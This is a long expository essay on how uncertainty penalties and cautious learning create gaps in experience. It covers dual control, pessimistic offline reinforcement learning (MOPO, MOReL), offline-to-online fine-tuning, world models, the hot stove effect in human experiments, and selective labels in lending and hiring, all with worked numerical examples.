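*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) approximates the expected cost of a signal as the sum of three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if all estimates are exact. The caution part covers uncertainty that the signal cannot reduce but can make more costly, and the probing part covers later uncertainty that the signal can reduce. In one of the paper's two-step test problems, the deterministic part is lowest at a signal of 2.53. The caution part rises with the signal and the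 probing part falls, and the sum of all three is lowest at 1.33. Extensive simulation put the true optimum at 1.63, so the approximation was somewhat too cautious.

### Adding some probing

*Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) explains that many practical designs start from the cautious controller and add a probing feature. For the simple plant, departing from the cautious signal by d adds (b̂² + p)d² to the immediate expected squared error, so small departures add very little error but large ones add a lot.

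The simplest of the several methods Ritschel describes is to set a minimum signal size. Whenever the cautious signal falls below the minimum, the controller sends the minimum in the same direction. In the drifting example, a minimum of 0.5 stops p from rising above about 1.26. The expected error settles at 1.88, while the cautious controller's rises slowly towards 2, and the controller with the minimum does better from the sixth step on. The real benefit should be larger, because the calculation leaves out any improvement in b̂. However, the designer has to guess a suitable minimum in advance, and the plant receives at least that much signal even when a weaker one would do. The rule also gives no direction if b̂ is exactly zero.

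With a cap on uncertainty, how much the controller probes depends on what it needs to know. In one version, p has to shrink by a set proportion in every step for as long as it exceeds b̂². This can increase the expected error, because the required reduction is the same however large a signal it takes. In the first step of the drifting example, bringing p from 1 down to 0.8 would take a signal of 1, and the expected error would be 2.25, which is worse than sending nothing. No signal could get p below 0.3, since the drift alone adds that much.

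The designer can also put a reward for information into the objective, so that the controller trades accuracy now against a better estimate later. This often produces several local optima, and the controller has to search for the best one numerically. One form of the reward avoids the search, and for the simple plant it gives

u = b̂w / (b̂² − ρp),

where ρ sets the weight on learning. With ρ = −1 this is the cautious controller, and with ρ = 0 it is certainty equivalence. In the drifting example, ρ = −0.5 is enough to prevent turn-off, and the signal settles at about 0.68. But the formula is touchy. With ρ = 0.2, the first signal would be 10, because the denominator is close to zero. Some later methods pay for information only inside safety limits, which rules out probes of that kind.

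The last remedy is to add a test signal to the cautious one, either all the time or at chosen moments. A common choice switches between two levels in a pattern that looks random. Suppose the controller adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability in the first step. This raises the expected error by 0.31, whereas a steady signal of 0.64 would have the same average power and raise it by only 0.07. But a changing signal can separate the effect of the gain from a constant offset in the output, which a steady one cannot do, and it needs no prior guess about which direction is right.

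### When probing pays

Probing is not always worthwhile. Bar-Shalom and Tse compared five control algorithms on seven two-step problems. In one problem, the estimated gain was zero, so a signal in either direction seemed as likely to do harm as good. Four of the algorithms sent no signal in the first step, for an average cost of 24.10. The fifth, which had an explicit probing term, sent a signal of 2.40 and reduced the cost to 18.70. The optimal signal was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

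In the other six problems, however, the probing algorithm did slightly worse than one that accounted for present uncertainty but didn't plan for future learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this to the short horizon and to accidental learning, in which a signal sent only to steer the plant also revealed enough about the gain. Probing helps most where ordinary operation wouldn't produce this accidental learning.

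The harm a mistaken model would do also matters. In Bar-Shalom's example, the controller doesn't know which of several candidate models is correct, has little time, and faces a heavy penalty for ending far from the target. A first signal of 5.09 gives an expected loss of 67.8. Raising the signal to 5.75 increases the loss only to 69.5, but lowering it to 4.35 increases the loss to 126.5, because the controller would probably not identify the right model in time.

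## World models that penalize uncertain predictions

A cautious controller has a single variance that measures how well it knows the plant. A neural-network world model has thousands or millions of parameters, and it can be accurate in some places and badly wrong in others. Designers therefore estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and subtract it from the reward the agent expects. The agent plans as usual but avoids uncertain places because the penalty lowers their expected reward.

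Most current versions derive from two papers from May 2020. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) reduces the reward in proportion to the uncertainty of the model's predictions, while *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli et al., 2020) ends the imagined run as soon as the model becomes unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still uses both to explain how an agent can learn offline from a model.

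### From uncertainty to avoidance

The MOPO recipe has four steps:

1. Train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the logged data. Each one takes a state s and an action a and predicts the next state and the reward. The networks start from different random settings, so they tend to agree where there are plenty of data and to differ where there are few.
2. For each state and action that comes up in planning, calculate an uncertainty u(s, a) from the networks' predictions.
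3. Replace the predicted reward r̂(s, a) with r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Train a policy on short imagined runs through the model, using the reduced rewards.

In an invented example, five networks predict how far the delivery robot will slide on the wet leaves, and their predictions range from 0 to 1 metre. If u is the widest gap between any two predictions, it is 1 for the leaves and 0.04 for the bare pavement of the detour. The predicted reward is 0.8 for the path and 0.6 for the detour. With λ at 0.5, the path scores 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 and the detour scores 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.58, so the robot takes the detour. It would cross the leaves only if λ were below about 0.21.

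Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized total reward is never higher than its real total reward. The proof expresses the error in a policy's predicted total reward as a sum of the model's errors at each step, weighted by their effect on later rewards.

The λ in the proof is very large, however. With rewards of at most 1 per step, and each step's reward counting 1 percent less than the one before, the formula gives λ = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities of the next state would then subtract 0.99 from the reward, almost the maximum for one step. The proof also requires u to bound the error, but practical versions use rules of thumb for u, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them and designers have to tune λ.

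The choice of u also matters. In MOPO, each network predicts a spread of outcomes, and u is the largest of these spreads. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies this as an aleatoric measure and compares it with measures of disagreement between the networks, which other researchers have since tried in MOPO. If one crossing in fifty over leaves ends in a wheelspin, even a well-trained network will keep predicting a wide spread for leaves, so a penalty on that spread can keep the robot away from a surface it already models accurately.

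### Halt states

Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a set limit, and unknown otherwise. When an imagined run reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty of κ at every step. With κ = 1 and the same 1 percent discount, ending up there is worth about −99. Nobody can check the true error directly, so *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a practical rule that treats a pair as unknown if the networks disagree by more than a threshold.

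Kidambi and colleagues point out that the model's predictions may be accurate even in an "unknown" place, but the agent can't guarantee that they are. The leafy path could be such a place.

The two methods differ most when an uncertain stretch is short. Suppose the leaves take three steps to cross and each step has a penalty of 0.5. Under MOPO the robot loses 1.5 in total, so it will cross if the shortcut gains it more than that. Under MOReL it loses 99 on the first step. Yu and colleagues consider the softer penalty an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. A high enough reward can also lead a MOPO agent out of a pessimism trap, while a MOReL agent stays in it for almost any reward.

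Both designs are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off imagined runs at unreliable transitions and shows that this is equivalent to a MOReL-style halt state with a reward of zero. That still deters the agent if it could have earned a positive reward by continuing. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses MOPO's penalty to train policies for physical robots in a world model learned from past data.

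### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives a general form of the idea, called pessimistic value iteration. In simplified notation, the algorithm calculates

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Ê[V(s′)] − Γ(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state s′, and Ê is the average over next states, estimated from the data. Γ(s, a) is a margin that covers the error of this estimate with high probability. If the agent can count its visits to each state, Γ shrinks as one over the square root of that count, like the margins in the bandit problem.

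The calculation runs backwards from the last step, so a penalty also lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. If a street leads to the leaves and nowhere else useful, its value includes the penalty on the leaves, even if the street itself is bare pavement that the robot knows well. The robot therefore turns onto another street before it reaches the leaves, and it collects little data even about the edge of the unfamiliar area.

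For an agent that can't collect new data, this is close to the best possible policy. Kidambi and colleagues calculate how far a MOReL policy can fall short of the best one. As the data set grows, most of the terms in their bound shrink to zero, and apart from any error in planning, what remains is

2R / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T],

where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total rewards range from −100 to 100. If the best policy enters unknown territory after 10 steps, the possible shortfall is about 181. If it does so after 500 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.3.

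Collecting more data from the same routine doesn't reduce this term, and the paper proves that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

### When the agent starts acting

Once the agent is online, it could collect different data, but it keeps the penalty, which discourages this. In the example, a thousand detours might reduce the networks' disagreement about pavement from 0.04 to 0.01. The detour's score would then rise from 0.58 to 0.595, while the score for the leaves would stay at 0.3. Retraining the model every night may make its predictions for the leaves drift, but the detours provide no data about leaves to correct them.

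Reversing the sign of the penalty turns it into a reason to explore. The 2020 paper on pessimistic value iteration says its penalty "simply flips the sign" of the bonus that online algorithms use for exploration. With r̂ + λu, the leaves score 1.3 and the detour 0.62, so the robot crosses the leaves. Suppose a few crossings reduce the disagreement to 0.1. If the path is really worth 0.8, it now scores 0.85 and the robot keeps using it. If it is worth only 0.3, it scores 0.35 and the robot goes back to the detour. The bonus shrinks because it leads the robot to collect data about the path, while the penalty lasts because it keeps the robot from collecting that data.

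*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this reversal to a language model. The method builds on random network distillation, an exploration technique in which one network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network. Its errors are small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. A curious agent is rewarded for large errors. Yu, Wu and Block instead subtract the error from each answer's score when choosing the best of several answers from the language model.

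The reward model that scores the answers has flaws, and the more candidates there are, the more often the highest score goes to a strange answer that exploits one. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy without the penalty peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and fell only to 81.1 percent. On a harder set of reasoning problems, from a domain the predictor had not trained on, accuracy with 512 candidates was 1.7 percent without the penalty and 11.0 percent with it. Choosing by familiarity alone, with no reward model, gave 22.1 percent.

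A curious agent has to keep training its predictor so that places it has visited stop counting as new. The cautious version trains its predictor once and leaves it fixed, which Yu, Wu and Block count as a practical advantage. It probably is one for choosing among answers, but a deployed system would keep penalizing an unusual kind of answer, however often that kind turned out to be right, unless someone updated the predictor.

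### Relaxing the penalty

Offline-to-online learning trains a policy on past data and then fine-tunes it with new experience. The obvious way to keep the first stage's pessimism from blocking exploration is to drop the uncertainty penalty when fine-tuning begins.

*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can go wrong. After pessimistic training, the critic, a network that estimates the value of each action, assigns very low values to unfamiliar actions. When ordinary online training takes over, these values can rise sharply, and the policy then shifts toward actions whose new values are no more reliable than the old ones.

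Their method first trains a new critic on the same past data without the pessimism. In their tests, a policy that followed this critic alone got much worse at the start and never recovered. They therefore use the value of the old policy's preferred action as a reference and lower the value of any other action that exceeds it. They also limit how far the policy can move during fine-tuning. The agent becomes less pessimistic about values in general but still starts close to its old behaviour.

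WSRL, a 2025 method by Zhou, Peng and colleagues, is simpler. It discards the past data, briefly runs the old policy in the new environment to recalibrate the critic, then continues with an ordinary online algorithm. The recalibration uses real experience, which Luo and colleagues' new critic lacks when fine-tuning begins.

### A pool of optimists and pessimists

Both methods carry a single policy into the online stage. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes preparing many policies and choosing among them later. Its method, HiP3, gives each policy two separate goals, a high predicted reward and a high confidence score. Uncertainty, u, is the largest spread that any network predicts, as in MOPO. The confidence score is exp(−u/1.5), which falls from 1 when u is 0 to about 0.37 when u is 1.5. An "optimistic" policy here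 favours predicted reward over confidence. It gets no bonus for uncertainty, so it resembles the greedy bandit agent more than the optimistic one.

The offline stage produces 100 policies along this range. In the online stage, each policy gets one trial of up to 500 steps on the new task, and the agent keeps the best five. A contextual bandit algorithm then selects which of the five acts in the current state at each step, and the agent fine-tunes only the policy that acted. The bandit algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the agent is optimistic about which policy to use even when that policy is pessimistic.

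The main tests used three simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. Past data came in four levels of quality, from random movement to a mixture that included expert runs. In the online stage, the task either stayed the same or had stronger gravity (11.5 instead of 9.8), more friction, added noise and different rewards. A score of 0 corresponds to random movement and 100 to an expert.

A separate experiment compared optimism with pessimism directly. It took one optimistic and one pessimistic policy from each of four pools, before the online task was known, and fine-tuned each on its own for 100,000 steps. These were the scores:

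| Past data | Same task, optimistic | Same task, pessimistic | New task, optimistic | New task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

In all four pairs, the pessimistic policy did better on the old task and the optimistic one did better on the new task, although in one case the difference was only 1.5 points. The paper suggests that optimistic policies explore beyond the old data while pessimistic ones stay where the model is confident. This would explain why the optimistic policies did better on the new task, but not why they scored higher there, on average, than on the task they had trained for, even though the changes were meant to make it harder. The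 reversal is consistent, but with only four pairs and no margins of error in the comparison, its cause remains uncertain.

The full method averaged 88.6 on the old tasks and 77.3 on the new ones. MBPO, which uses a world model but no past data, came next with 71.9 and 59.4. The three main methods that did start from past data did worse than MBPO on the new tasks, averaging between 40 and 45. Inherited caution may be part of the reason, but those three also lacked a world model, and MBPO beat them on the old tasks too.

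In a harder test, with gravity at 13.5, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL 52.9. More than two thirds of that gap came from one of the six data sets, the hopper with random data, where HiP3 scored 65.4 and WSRL 9.5. Their scores were much closer on the other five, and WSRL was slightly ahead on one of them.

The variety of policies seems to matter. HiP3 averaged 82.1 on four of the new tasks, while a version that trained five policies with fixed weights on reward and confidence averaged 62.6. Across all twelve new tasks, the agent used its most common policy for only 42 percent of steps on average. This suggests that the right degree of pessimism varies between states as well as between tasks.

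The trials used to pick the five best policies run on the new task but don't count towards the 100,000 steps. A hundred trials of up to 500 steps each could add another 50,000. In the paper, ranking the policies from past data alone, which needs no such trials, lowered the average on four tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4.

Performance also gets worse before it improves. In 24 runs, HiP3 took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and the slowest run took 38,000. A simulated hopper can fall repeatedly during that time without harm. For real deployments, the paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback. Methods that confine exploration to a safe set go further.

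### Caution that an agent learns

In all these designs, engineers build in the rule that uncertainty is bad, but they don't have to specify which actions are safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can work out for itself which actions are safe. Their agent receives an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, but the agent is given only its number.

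The agent trains an ensemble of networks to predict rewards, then looks for a policy that does well when the predictions are unfavourable. In the most cautious version, it repeatedly draws 20 networks and improves its policy against the one that gives the lowest value. After training on 60,000 pictures of digits, it sees pictures of clothes or letters for the first time.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), the first version of the paper, explains why this leads the agent to choose the eleventh action. That action's reward was the same for every digit, so all the networks also predict 0.25 for it when the picture shows a shoe. They disagree about the other ten actions, and for each of those, at least one network is likely to predict a reward near zero.

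When the agent handled unfamiliar pictures one at a time, the most cautious version asked for help with 89 percent of the clothes and 68 percent of the letters. An agent that followed the average prediction asked for help with about 2 percent of the clothes and 1 percent of the letters. The cautious agent asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of familiar digits, so it made few unnecessary requests there. When it had to find one policy for all the clothes together, it asked for help only 29 percent of the time. A network that predicts low rewards for one shoe may predict high rewards for another, so the worst case is less severe over many pictures.

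In a driving task that required some planning, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but could also appear on it in the test. The cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Agents that followed the average prediction drove at full speed almost all the time, as they had in training.

A pessimistic agent needs at least one option that it knows well enough to fall back on. With 1 percent of the digits and some noise in the rewards, making the agent more pessimistic didn't lead it to ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking, the eleventh action, reliably gives a reward of 0.25.

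The agent learns here which action is safe, but the designers still set its degree of caution. It doesn't learn anything after deployment, because the experiment tested its first reaction to something new. It would ask for help with the ten-thousandth shoe as it did with the first. Continuing to learn from its own rewards would not change that, since another reward of 0.25 gives it no information about the other ten actions. To stop asking, it would need to receive the helper's answer as new data.

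### What imagination can and cannot add

An agent with a world model can imagine thousands of crossings of the leaves without moving. MOPO and HiP3 both train policies on imagined runs like these. An agent can use these runs to work out that two familiar streets join into a shorter route, or that an uncertain area doesn't lead to anything worth having. But every imagined crossing comes from the networks' existing predictions and some random numbers, so it gives the agent no new information about leaves.

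Training the networks on their own predictions can still make the agent more confident. If engineers averaged the five predicted slides, getting 0.3 metres for instance, and trained all five networks on that figure, the networks would stop disagreeing and the penalty would disappear. The robot would then cross the leaves with no more evidence than before. This is one way to produce the fault in disagreement measures that Young describes.

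A better representation can help an agent learn more from the same data. Kidambi and colleagues note that a model built on physics may allow stronger guarantees in places the agent hasn't been. For example, if the model includes a friction coefficient, measurements on wet tiles can help it predict how slippery other wet surfaces are, such as wet leaves. This prediction relies partly on the physics, so it is reliable only if leaves behave like the surfaces on which the physics has proved right.

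Data from other robots are a more direct source. A hundred robots that share their records make as many trips in 78 days as one robot makes in 21 years, so even rare accidental crossings of leaves soon accumulate. But if all hundred run the same cautious policy and none ever crosses leaves, the fleet learns no more about leaves than a single robot does.

### Learning from video

Video can cover places that no robot in the fleet has visited. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is probably the largest test of how much a robot can learn from video. The researchers first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene. Then they trained a second part, which predicts the effects of actions, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the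 goal.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. On average, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and a box in 65 percent. The robots in those laboratories did not need to explore first, because other robots had already done so. The 62 hours of robot data came from arms that people steered by remote control. The experiment shows that a model can carry knowledge over from video, but because V-JEPA 2 has no penalty for uncertainty, it doesn't show how much video would reduce a pessimistic planner's uncertainty.

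Those 62 hours included the commands that caused each movement, which the million hours of video usually did not. A clip of a cyclist crossing wet leaves doesn't record how hard she braked, and her tyres and weight are different from the robot's. The robot has to learn the effects of its own commands from data collected on a body like its own.

People also choose when to act, and this can make a video misleading even if the bodies match. A crossing might end in a slip 2 percent of the time when the leaves are dry and 20 percent when they are wet. If people mostly avoid wet days, so that 95 percent of the crossings on video are dry, the video shows a slip rate of 2.9 percent. A robot that crosses every day, half the time on wet leaves, would slip on 11 percent of its crossings. The model can correct for this if the video shows whether the leaves were wet. If people judged by something off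 camera, it can't, and more video of the same kind will only make it more confident in the wrong slip rate.

### Simulators with outside knowledge

*The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes a simulator that combines video with data from Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo started with Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and adapted it to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The simulator can generate rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, that Waymo's cars are unlikely to have encountered even in the nearly 200 million miles they had driven by then without a human driver.

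Engineers can also change what the car does in the simulator. In one of Waymo's examples, the real car gave way to another, and the simulator shows what might have happened if it had driven on more confidently. A cautious agent's own records don't show this. Unlike the delivery robot's imagined crossings, the simulation draws on a large body of video from outside the fleet.

The simulator's answer is more trustworthy on the parts that the outside data support. Videos provide plenty of evidence about what a tornado looks like but none about how an elephant appears to Waymo's lidar, so the model has to infer that from the objects the lidar has recorded. Whether another driver would have braked if the taxi had not given way depends on how people respond to a more assertive taxi. A fleet that usually gives way has few examples of that, so the simulator has the least evidence about the behaviour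 that caution has kept rare. Engineers can test its prediction against real cases only if some car has driven on instead of giving way.

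## Evidence from people, employers and lenders

People and organizations can develop the same gaps in experience as a robot designed to be cautious, just by repeating what has worked. Psychologists have studied this in laboratory games, and economists have studied it in a large firm's hiring records.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) gave the name "hot stove effect" to the tendency of underestimates to go uncorrected. They used it to explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change. A learner that repeats its successes will be biased against risky and new options even if it doesn't dislike risk or change.

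*Cautious Exploitation*, a later study of how organizations learn, describes their approach as a choice between two options by a learner that moves its belief part of the way towards each new result. In an invented example, a familiar option always pays 9, while a risky one pays 0 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 10. The learner starts with a correct estimate of that average, always takes the option with the higher estimate, and moves the estimate halfway towards each payoff. Half of all learners get a 0 first, which lowers their estimate to 5, and they never try the risky option again. Most of the others soon abandon it too, because a single 0 lowers their estimate below 9 even after two payoffs of 20. If the risky option instead paid exactly 10 every time, all the learners would keep choosing it.

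New options also have the disadvantage that an organization is usually bad at them at first, so its early results understate what they would yield with practice.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, as does less reliable memory. If the learner in the example moves its estimate only a twentieth of the way each time, it leaves the new option at the start only after three zeros in a row, which has a probability of one in eight. A bad enough run will come eventually, so slow learning only postpones the mistake here. Denrell and March also point out that a slow learner stays longer with options that really are poor. If the new option always gave 5, the fast learner would leave after one try and the slow one after five.

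*Cautious Exploitation* tested slow learning in simulations with many more options. When results were noisy, organizations did well if they changed their beliefs slowly and nearly always chose their current favourite. When one try showed what an option was worth, they needed to explore deliberately, because otherwise they stopped at the first satisfactory option.

### Careful reasoners underestimate too

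*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that most Bayesian learners, who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, also end up underestimating an option, so crude updating is not the only cause.

Suppose learners repeatedly choose between a familiar option that always yields 0.5 and a new one that succeeds 60 percent of the time, with each success worth 1. They start out considering every success rate for the new option equally likely, and choose it as long as their estimate of its rate is at least 0.5. With this starting belief, the estimate falls below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes, which happens at some point with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Two thirds of the learners therefore abandon the better option for good, although each has reasoned correctly from the results so far. The remaining third keep using it, and their estimates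 settle close to 0.6. A learner that planned ahead would give up less readily, but still could.

Denrell also shows that the bias remains even if a low estimate makes the learner sample less rather than stop. For example, an employer hires ten graduates from a new college. The college's graduates have a true average rating of 5, but the first ten average either 4 or 6, with equal probability. After a good first group the employer hires ten more, and after a bad one only two more. If the later hires average exactly 5, the overall average is 5.5 in the first case and about 4.2 in the second. The overestimate has shrunk from 1 point to 0.5, but the underestimate has shrunk only from 1 point to about 0.8.

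### Showing people what they missed

An experimenter can check whether missing feedback is the cause by supplying it. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, did this with 101 people recruited online, who played beekeepers. Each hive held one of 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. Only two of these features determined whether a bee was dangerous. The four varieties with one combination of those features, such as stripes and double wings, were dangerous, and the other twelve were friendly. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

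One group learned about a hive only by harvesting from it. When people in the other group avoided a hive, they still found out whether its bees were friendly and what they would have earned by harvesting. After 64 rounds, both groups took a surprise test without feedback. People who had also learned about the hives they avoided chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the others.

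Players without full feedback tended to choose as if only one feature mattered. A player who decides that stripes alone mean danger will avoid all four dangerous varieties, but also four friendly ones. She never gets stung, but because she avoids the friendly ones, she never learns that they would give her honey. Rich and Gureckis measured how closely each person's choices matched the better-fitting of the two possible one-feature rules. A perfect player would match such a rule 75 percent of the time. The average was 74 percent with full feedback and 83 percent without it. Random errors would not explain the higher figure, since they make a match with any rule less likely.

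People without full feedback also estimated that 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2 percent for people with full feedback. The true figure was 25 percent. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, but Rich and Gureckis note that it agrees with an experiment by Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in which people who learned by approaching or avoiding things also came to see their surroundings as worse than they were.

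Less feedback could be harmful in itself, whichever hives it covers. To separate the two explanations, Rich and Gureckis ran a similar task on a computer model of how people learn categories. The model got stuck when it received feedback only on the items it approached, but not when it received feedback on the same number of items chosen at random. The harm therefore came from the link between the model's choices and what it observed. The delivery robot's trap depends on the same link.

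Rich and Gureckis also simulated a possible remedy. They hid one random feature in a quarter of the rounds, which forced the model to use features it would otherwise have ignored. This hurt its performance after four blocks of 16 rounds, the length of the human experiment, but improved it after twenty blocks. They had not yet tried this on people.

The beekeepers lost little from their mistakes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested nearly everywhere and got stung often. Over one round of all 16 varieties, avoiding the four friendly ones forfeits 8 cents, while harvesting from the four dangerous ones loses 40 cents. People without full feedback also harvested more at the start, apparently to learn. Rich and Gureckis acknowledge that the original form of the hot stove effect, with a single risky option,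 has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

### A habit that works against the effect

One possible reason is that people tend to judge options by a small sample of their experience, which often contains no rare events. Fujikawa (2009) tested a choice in which this habit and the hot stove effect favour different options, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. In each of 400 rounds, 42 students in Kyoto pressed one of two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. Reliance on small samples favours the risky button, because it pays more in four rounds out of five. The hot stove effect favours the safe button, because a zero can put people off the risky one.

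The students pressed the risky button 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in earlier experiments with the same payoffs. In another problem, the risky button paid 32 points one time in ten, so both the hot stove effect and reliance on small samples discouraged students from pressing it. They pressed it 22 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in the earlier experiments. Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect is stronger than the earlier work suggested, and about as important as reliance on small samples.

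This evidence is weaker than the beekeeper experiment. It compares students in one laboratory with different people in another, and nobody saw what the other button would have paid. In the first problem, three of the 42 students pressed the risky button exactly once in 400 rounds, as someone might after an early zero. But two never pressed it, so a bad result can't have discouraged them. The stakes were also tiny, since a student who always took the sure 3 points gave up an average of 80 points, worth about 20 US cents.

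Some people are pessimistic about options they have never tried. In Guo and Yu's *Why so gloomy?* (2018), 107 students played games of 15 rounds, choosing in each round among four fishing holes with fixed but unknown success rates. The researchers asked 32 of the students to estimate the rates of the holes they had never chosen. In three of four environments, the estimates were significantly below the true average. The estimates also did not differ significantly between lakes with a true average of 67 percent and lakes with one of 33 percent, although the students had seen sample catches from each lake.

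Guo and Yu suggest that this pessimism may be useful. The students behaved as if the success rates might change at any moment. In simulations, players with that mistaken belief earned more if they also underrated the options, probably because they were less tempted to leave a good one. The students earned only slightly less than the best possible strategy would have. Underrating an untried option therefore does little harm if the option in use is good enough or the game is short.

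### Lenders who see only their own loans

Lenders can't get the full feedback that some of the beekeepers received. If a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the "labels", or known outcomes, exist only for the people the bank accepted.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) analyses a lender that gains 1 − c when a borrower repays, loses c when a borrower defaults, and gets nothing when it refuses a loan. If profit is its only aim, the lender does best to lend whenever the probability of repayment is at least c. But it has to estimate that probability from its own records, which contain no outcomes for the kinds of applicant its old rule always refused.

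Suppose c is 0.8 and the lender has always refused people without a credit history, 90 percent of whom would repay. Each loan to them would earn 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that retraining on past loans may never reveal this. When the lender tests new rules on its records, a rule that refuses these people scores as well as one that accepts them, because none of them are in the records. The lender can therefore choose a rule with the top score and still miss the profit. If it does, its new loans add no records of these people, and the gap in its data remains. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that such gaps may be one reason prediction errors are often larger for minority groups.

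Their solution is a partly random rule that gives every kind of applicant a chance of acceptance. Suppose 1,000 people without a credit history apply each year and the lender accepts 5 percent of them at random. If only 60 percent of such applicants repay, the 50 trial loans lose 10 units. If 90 percent repay, lending to all 1,000 would earn 100 units a year. The lender could expect about 30 repayments from the trial loans in the first case and 45 in the second, so one year of trials would usually show which repayment rate is closer to the truth.

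The right number of trial loans depends on their cost and on how long the lender can use what it learns from them, as in the bandit problem. IBM Research (2021) proposes choosing the policy with the highest total profit over time, with later profits discounted. This total includes any losses made while learning.

Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the lender's files contain everything that affects both its decisions and repayment. If loan officers also relied on personal impressions, the people they accepted might be more likely to repay than rejected applicants with identical files. The lender would then overestimate how often the rejected applicants would have repaid. Anyone who estimates the outcomes of rejected people from those of accepted people faces the same problem.

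### Interviewing people in order to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their files, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires.

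The researchers trained two algorithms on the interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose whom to interview among the applicants of the following 16 months. The supervised algorithm picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired, like the greedy bandit agent. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √( (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) ).

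Here x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is their average, and V describes how much the characteristics vary, individually and together, in the training data. The bonus is large for people who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the data.

With only one yes-or-no characteristic and 2,500 past interviews, the next applicant who has the characteristic gets a bonus of about 0.39 if 25 of the interviewees had it, but only 0.04 if half of them did. As with the optimistic bandit agent, the bonus shrinks as results come in.

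These were the results, with each method choosing the same number of people:

| | Recruiters | Supervised | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees hired (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Li and colleagues did not program the exploring algorithm to increase diversity. When they removed race, ethnicity and gender from its data, the Black and Hispanic share fell to about 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure.

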